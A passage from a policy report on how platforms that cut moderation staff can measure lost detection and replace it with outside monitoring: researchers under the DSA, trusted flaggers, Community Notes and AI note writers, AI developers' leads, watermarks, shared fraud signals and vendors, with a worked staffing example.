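| Of those, already known to the platform | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Share already known | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The last row is a rough estimate of recall. It falls only when detection gets worse. The platform's internal case records would show which networks it removed without announcing the removal.

The estimate probably overstates recall for quiet networks, because noisy ones are easier for everyone to find. The auditor has to leave out networks that the platform learned about from the outsiders, which requires dated case files. If outsiders lose access to a platform's data, they will find fewer networks, and that drop can look like a fall in abuse.

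The ten outside discoveries in this example are also too few to distinguish 40% from 20% reliably. An auditor would need about 80 from each year. A platform could add test cases by having a separate team build harmless fake networks that imitate known operations. It would not warn its investigators, and would record how many of the networks they find and how long it takes.

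## Choosing other ways to monitor

A platform that has lost reviewers or investigators can get some of the same information from outside. Universities, charities, volunteers, AI developers, banks and contractors all find abuse that platforms miss. Most of them can't remove it, so they report it to the platform, whose staff or software still have to act on it. Relying on these groups after a cut can therefore add work as well as save it.

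### Independent researchers

Outside researchers measured the rise in hate on Twitter, counted Grok's sexualised images and tested which platforms remove bought likes. Their great advantage is that they can apply the same definition of abuse before and after a staff cut, or across several platforms. They can't normally see private messages, payment details or device records, so they are better at measuring public abuse than at working out who is behind it. Their studies often appear months after the events they describe. Universities, charities and public funders pay for most of this work.

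Researchers' access to data has shrunk since the layoffs began. Twitter ended its free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026).

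Some organisations that used such data have also closed. The Stanford Internet Observatory shut down, and in 2025 the US government closed the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Platforms may therefore get fewer outside leads while also having fewer investigators to find their own.

#### Data access under the DSA

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms, meaning those with more than 45 million users in the EU. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. For non-public data, they have to apply to a national regulator, which vets them first.

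Non-public data would be far more useful for judging a staffing cut. Platforms record which posts their software flags, and they constantly run experiments on their own features. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that covered both kinds of data. With the right records, researchers could calculate how long flagged posts waited for a reviewer before and after a layoff.

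The conditions for vetted access to platform data are strict. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough. They must also belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work, meet security standards and study a systemic risk in the EU. A study of three platforms needs three applications. The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision, and for most large platforms that country is Ireland.

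One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the system opened. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator replied 114 days later and found fault with five of the application's seven parts. For example, it found that the team hadn't sufficiently proved its independence or data security, even though two members had taken part in a pilot project on how to apply.

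The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said the process was improving, although nobody had yet obtained any data. Regulators had still not approved any applications when Weller spoke in September.

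Vetted access is too slow to catch a fall in detection as it happens. Someone who applied on the day of a layoff could wait nearly four months just for a rejection. Researchers could still compare detection before and after the cut later, if the platform kept its records. A regulator could ask it to preserve removed posts, classifier scores and review times from the year before a cut and the year after, which would cost little and wouldn't depend on any application succeeding.

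The Commission has enforced the rules on public data more firmly, fining X and accepting commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Platforms and researchers still disagree about which data count as public.

Auditors can also use the risk assessments and independent audits that the DSA requires every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of these documents. Platforms pay for the audits, but the auditors they hire sometimes contradict them. FTI Consulting, for instance, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Scott and Jahangir warn that the documents don't establish whether users are safe.

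### Trusted flaggers

A trusted flagger does some of the work of a platform's investigators. The best public account of this work is the *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026) by Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation whose reports led Meta to remove about 5.9 million ads in 2025. Its analysts collected suspicious ads from Meta's public ad library, then looked for pages that linked to the same fraudulent websites, so one report could cover part of a large network. From April to December, Debunk.org sent Meta 1,468 reports, and Meta removed 26,255 Facebook pages as a result. On average, each report led to the removal of about 18 pages and 4,000 ads.

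The largest network used thousands of pages, many with "Dr." in their names, to advertise unproven medical treatments. Reporting the pages as well as the ads matters because an advertiser can easily replace a deleted ad. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, described one page that had run 2,100 ads, mostly for unapproved medical products. Dozens of its ads had already been removed, but it was still running dozens more in June 2025.

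Meta acted on 99.8% of Debunk.org's reports, which is good evidence that the reports were accurate but doesn't show what share of scams the group found. The Record reported that Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025. Debunk.org's total of 5.9 million ads equals about 4% of that figure, but the comparison is rough because the total includes gambling ads, which Meta may count separately.

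The reports were much less effective at stopping ads quickly. Meta took an average of 75.4 hours to decide on a report, with weekly averages ranging from 7.4 hours to 332.8, or almost two weeks. One network, which impersonated Interpol and other authorities and offered "refunds" to scam victims, often ran its ads for only 6 to 15 hours. Even if Debunk.org had reported one of these ads the moment it appeared, Meta would typically have decided at least 60 hours after the ad stopped running. Removing the page could still prevent later ads.

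Auditors could use these response times as an early sign of a staff shortage. If a flagger sends about the same number and type of reports each month, and the platform takes much longer to answer them after a layoff, a shortage of reviewers is a plausible reason. The weekly figures vary so much that an auditor would need several months of data from both before and after the layoff.

The DSA gives trusted flaggers' reports priority but doesn't require platforms to pay flaggers, so they need grants or other income. They also have to set up a reporting channel with each platform. Greece Fact Check (2026), another trusted flagger, records that Google recognised it in February 2025, Meta in March, and X, TikTok and others later. Trusted flagger status covers only illegal content, so it is less useful for bullying that breaks a platform's rules but not the law. Flaggers who rely on Meta's ad library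 will also miss ads that Meta has already removed from the library's search results, as well as scams in private messages.

### Crowd-written notes

Crowd-written notes are the substitute most directly connected to layoffs. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that Elon Musk dismissed many of the staff responsible for fact-checking at Twitter and turned to Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta built its own version using X's published code.

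X's main scoring model estimates how user *u* will rate note *n* as

*μ* + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*<sub>*u*</sub>*f*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where *μ* is a general average and *i*<sub>*u*</sub> is how generous the user tends to be. The terms *f*<sub>*u*</sub> and *f*<sub>*n*</sub> place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software learns from past ratings. If a note pleases only one side, the last term absorbs most of its support. What remains is *i*<sub>*n*</sub>, the note's helpfulness across viewpoints, and it must reach 0.40 before X publishes the note.

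The software also pulls this score towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the score is approximately

*i*<sub>*n*</sub> = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97),

where *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is how far they exceed, on average, what the software would expect from those users' generosity and viewpoints. A note with an *r* of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with an *r* of 0.5 needs 36.

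The rule makes it harder for a few friends to publish a bad note, but it also makes good notes wait for volunteers. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every other test in the main model. A third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few in number. Among the older notes in this group, 69% received no further ratings from established raters after the first three days. A shortage of raters therefore works much like a shortage of reviewers, except that X can't tell volunteers to start with the most harmful posts.

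X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Earlier studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement came before its note, and that the note cut later reposts by 46%. By these figures, a published note prevents roughly 9% of a post's total spread. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites a study in which X never showed the accurate notes that volunteers had proposed for 74% of misleading posts. With those posts included, the average reduction in spread is only 2% to 3%.

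#### Notes written by AI

AI has largely solved the shortage of note writers. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run bots that propose notes, though human volunteers still decide which ones appear. In an early count, eight bots wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that users saw each day. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing 52% of published notes, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team.

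Notes by X's AI writer received only 22% of all ratings, so it used volunteers' time efficiently. It selects posts that are likely to earn a successful note, and it can delete a failing note after as few as three ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI, which suggests that the AI covers posts that people would not have written notes for. The number of notes published each day rose by 86% in about a year.

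An independent test was also fairly positive. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) ran its own AI note writer on X for three months. Volunteers of all political leanings rated its notes as more helpful than human ones. X still published only 13% of them, against 18% of human notes, probably because the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. However, the AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It did best on subjects such as health, where it could cite established authorities, but there may be no authoritative source that contradicts a new deepfake.

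Volunteers can also work with AI on drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature X added in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements.

Critics worry that a few bots now dominate a system meant for the public. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted only 27 enrolled AI accounts in data up to March 2026. Indicator argues that the power to correct posts is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, told Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes. Both points can be right. Volunteers can reject a bad AI note, but if every bot wrongly classifies a post as harmless, they may never see a note on it.

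#### Where notes don't help

Community notes are weakest against networks of fake accounts, the abuse that most needs detecting, because those accounts can join as raters. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. The Oversight Board advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until the company could show its safeguards worked.

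Meta's notes apply only to public, unpaid posts, so they can't stop a scam ad or a threat in a private message. They don't penalize the poster or reduce how many people see the post, so a correction under a fake nude would do little for the woman in the image. Meta says in *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that notes are "not a replacement for our content moderation".

Publishing more Community Notes, and publishing them faster, would help with misleading public posts. Under a rule proposed by Laprevotte, X would publish a note when its ratings are stronger than those of several previously published notes. Applied to past data, the rule would have published about 36,000 more notes from a set of 857,000 proposals, but notes published under both this rule and X's own would have appeared only about an hour earlier.

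### AI developers

Companies that run AI models can sometimes see abuse before it reaches a platform. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for 50 versions of an investment pitch in Bengali, the company has a record of the requests and the account that made them. It may also find similar pitches written for several social networks, while each network would see only the pitches posted there.

Such leads have already produced takedowns. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Meta to the International Burke Institute. The developers pay for this detection, so a platform gets the leads free. But OpenAI can close only a fraudster's OpenAI account, not their Facebook or X accounts, so the platform still needs an investigator to follow up.

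A developer can't see what people do with other companies' models. The largest blind spot is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without the developer seeing the requests. Someone who loses an OpenAI account has an obvious reason to switch to one of these. Developers' threat reports therefore probably overrepresent careless operators, and a fall in reported cases wouldn't prove that abuse had fallen. Even when a developer can see the requests, it may not recognise the abuse, since a scammer's polite message about a late payment can look like ordinary business.

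Developers may also be slow to look for misuse of their own products. Scott and Jahangir found that X, in its 2026 risk assessment, accepts that AI makes synthetic intimate images cheaper to produce but treats this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. Only months earlier, X itself had hosted sexualised images made by Grok.

### Provenance marks

Some AI tools mark the images and videos they make with Content Credentials or an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture or sound. A platform's software can check for these marks in moments without a reviewer.

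The marks work only if several steps succeed. Suppose 1,000 deepfakes reach a platform. If 60% come from tools that add marks, half of those marks survive editing and re-uploading, and the platform labels 70% of the files that still have them, only 210 get a label. Metadata is especially easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it.

TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, according to Scott and Jahangir. They point out that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-made content on TikTok. The labelled videos would be 76% of the total if users uploaded 100 million AI videos, but 15% if they uploaded 500 million.

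An auditor could directly measure how well a platform labels AI-generated videos by making 200 harmless ones with different AI tools, cropping or re-recording half of them, uploading them all and counting the labels. Repeating the test every quarter would show whether labelling got worse after the platform lost engineers. The unedited half would test whether the platform reads the AI tools' marks when they are intact, and the edited half would show how easily a fraudster could avoid a label.

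An AI label doesn't show whether a video breaks the platform's rules. Most AI-made videos are harmless, and the ad with the fake cricketer is fraudulent whether or not it has a label. Fraudsters can also choose tools that don't add marks. Labeling AI content is therefore no substitute for fraud reviewers.

### Signals shared by platforms, banks and police

A single scam might use an Instagram ad, a WhatsApp group, a website and a bank account. Each company sees only part of the scam, so companies can find more of it by sharing phone numbers, web addresses and account details.

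In October 2026, Britain's National Crime Agency hosted 15 law enforcement agencies and 15 tech companies in London for an operation against scam networks in West Africa. *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’* (Martin, 2026) reports that police in Ghana and Nigeria arrested or detained 28 people. Ghanaian police identified 117 suspected trafficking victims, as well as 89 scam victims who had lost an estimated $8.3 million in total, or about $93,000 each. Participants called the operation the largest joint effort against scams so far (Starks, 2026, *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*).

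The case shows how valuable a platform's investigators can be to others. A US attorney said the operation began with information from Meta. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) mentions 14 other tech companies, as well as agencies from ten countries. If Meta had lost the people who assembled that information, its partners might not have known where to start. Participation was voluntary, so a company that needs to save money can stop taking part.

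The number of accounts removed is harder to interpret. The US Department of Justice said the tech companies together removed more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups. Meta gave the same figure for Facebook and Instagram alone, which would leave almost none for the other 14 companies. Three weeks earlier, Digital Journal had reported that Meta, with help from the Singapore police, had acted against 3.7 million scammers' accounts. Meta's two totals may match by coincidence, but an auditor should ask Meta whether any accounts appear in both.

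In the three months to early December, Meta removed 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts with suspected links to rings in Nigeria and Ivory Coast, according to CP24's *Meta removes 1.8 million ‘sextortion’ accounts from Nigeria, Ivory Coast* (2026). This figure may overlap with the other two totals, so adding all three could count the same account two or three times.

Banks can tell platforms which scams succeeded. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* describes a programme in which Meta exchanges information with more than 50 financial institutions. By December 2025, the programme had led directly to the removal of tens of thousands of accounts, profiles and pages. That is under 1% of the 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres that Meta says it removed in 2025. Still, a customer's complaint is much better evidence of harm than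 a classifier's score, and one confirmed payment can lead investigators to the rest of a network.

Bank reports usually arrive too late to help the first victim, because the customer has to realise what happened and tell the bank, which then has to tell the platform. But once the platform has the scammer's web address or phone number, its software can immediately block later copies of the scam.

Shared hashes serve a similar purpose for intimate images. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults create hashes of their own pictures without uploading the pictures. Participating platforms can then block copies, but not newly generated fakes.

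### Outside vendors and open-source tools

Outside vendors can supply trained reviewers, detection software or both. Unlike the other substitutes, they can remove abuse themselves if the platform gives them permission. A vendor that serves several platforms may also have seen the same scam elsewhere. Platforms usually pay vendors by the hour or by the item. A vendor generally sees only the items it receives, so it won't notice a new kind of fraud that the platform's software never flags.

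A contract is also easier to end than a department is to close. X's contract with the vendor that helped it detect child abuse material ended, and Telus lost its Meta contract in Barcelona. A platform that replaces its own reviewers with a vendor should therefore keep the rules, labelled examples and test results itself. It should also ask how many people the vendor has for each language, because a vendor that promises "24-hour coverage" may have only one Polish speaker, who works on weekdays.

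Open-source tools are free to use, and some are good. CoPE, the small model that applies written rules to English text, is publicly available. It takes under a fifth of a second per decision, so one data-centre chip could label more than 430,000 posts a day. ROOST, a non-profit founded in 2025, publishes free safety software, including a tool that the chat platform Discord originally developed for writing detection rules. X has also published the code for its AI note writer.

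Engineers and policy staff still have to install these tools, connect them to the platform's data, write the rules and investigate when results look wrong. X cut 80% of its safety engineers, so it would have had more trouble using free software than a company that had kept its engineers. Abusers can also download a public model and test their posts against it until one passes, so a platform should combine the model with private signals such as an account's age and history.

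### Matching substitutes to types of abuse

The table compares how well each substitute fits the three kinds of abuse. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that someone at the platform acts on the results.

| Substitute | Fraud | Harassment and sexual imagery | Fake accounts | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Public ads | Public posts | Good for known campaigns | Months |
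| Trusted flaggers | Good for ad networks | Illegal content only | Good when accounts share links | Days |
| Crowd-written notes | Poor | Poor | Poor, and open to manipulation | About a day |
| AI developers | Useful leads | Can block requests to their own models | Useful leads | Varies |
| Provenance marks | Poor | Poor | Poor | Seconds |
| Shared signals | Good | Good for known images | Good | Seconds once someone has shared the signal |
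| Vendors and open-source tools | Good if tested | Needs trained people | Good for bulk accounts | Seconds to hours |

None of these monitoring methods is good at detecting new harassment in private messages. The recipient may be the only person who can report it, and someone with enough context has to read the report. A platform that can afford to keep only a few specialists should probably assign them to reviewing these reports and investigating networks.

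### A worked choice for a mid-sized platform

Suppose a social network with 10 million users in the EU had 40 reviewers on duty each day and now has 20. Each reviewer decides 240 items a shift, so the team can handle 4,800 a day, down from 9,600. About 9,000 items arrive each day, so about 4,200 are left without a decision.

The platform is too small for the DSA's vetted access system, so researchers can't study it that way. The platform could invite a university to test its detection twice a year, which would give it an outside check but wouldn't shorten the queue.

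Crowd-written notes would be a poor choice. X publishes 9% of proposed notes, so publishing 50 a day would take about 560 proposals. If each proposal got ten ratings, volunteers would have to submit 5,600 ratings a day, more than the number of decisions the remaining reviewers make. The notes would also leave most of the scams and private harassment in place.

Shared signals and open-source software are more promising. The platform could block web addresses that banks and other companies have confirmed as fraudulent, and use software to remove obvious bulk accounts. It should test both methods on old cases first. The next table shows what the daily queue might look like if both methods work well.

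| Type of item | Arrive each day | Settled by software | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected scams | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Harassment and sexual imagery | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Suspected fake accounts | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Outside reports and random checks | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 9,400 | 4,000 | 5,400 |

The last 400 items are new work, made up of 100 reports from flaggers, banks and AI developers, and 300 random checks of the software's decisions. People still handle all harassment cases, because software without access to the history between two users would make too many mistakes.

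The 20 reviewers can decide 4,800 of the remaining 5,400 items, so the platform needs three more reviewers on duty, whom it could hire through a vendor. If the software settles only half as many items as expected, people will have 7,400 to review and the platform will need 11 more reviewers instead of three. It should arrange access to 11 vendor reviewers before it starts, and reduce the number only after the software has worked for several weeks. It also needs at least one investigator to follow up the outside reports, since a tip about one account may lead to hundreds of others.

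The platform can use the random checks to decide when to bring reviewers back. If the software is wrong in 5% of its decisions, the 300 daily checks will find about 15 mistakes. After a week, the platform can estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. If the number of mistakes rises to 30 a day and stays there, the platform should find out which type of item is causing them and return those items to reviewers while its engineers fix the problem.
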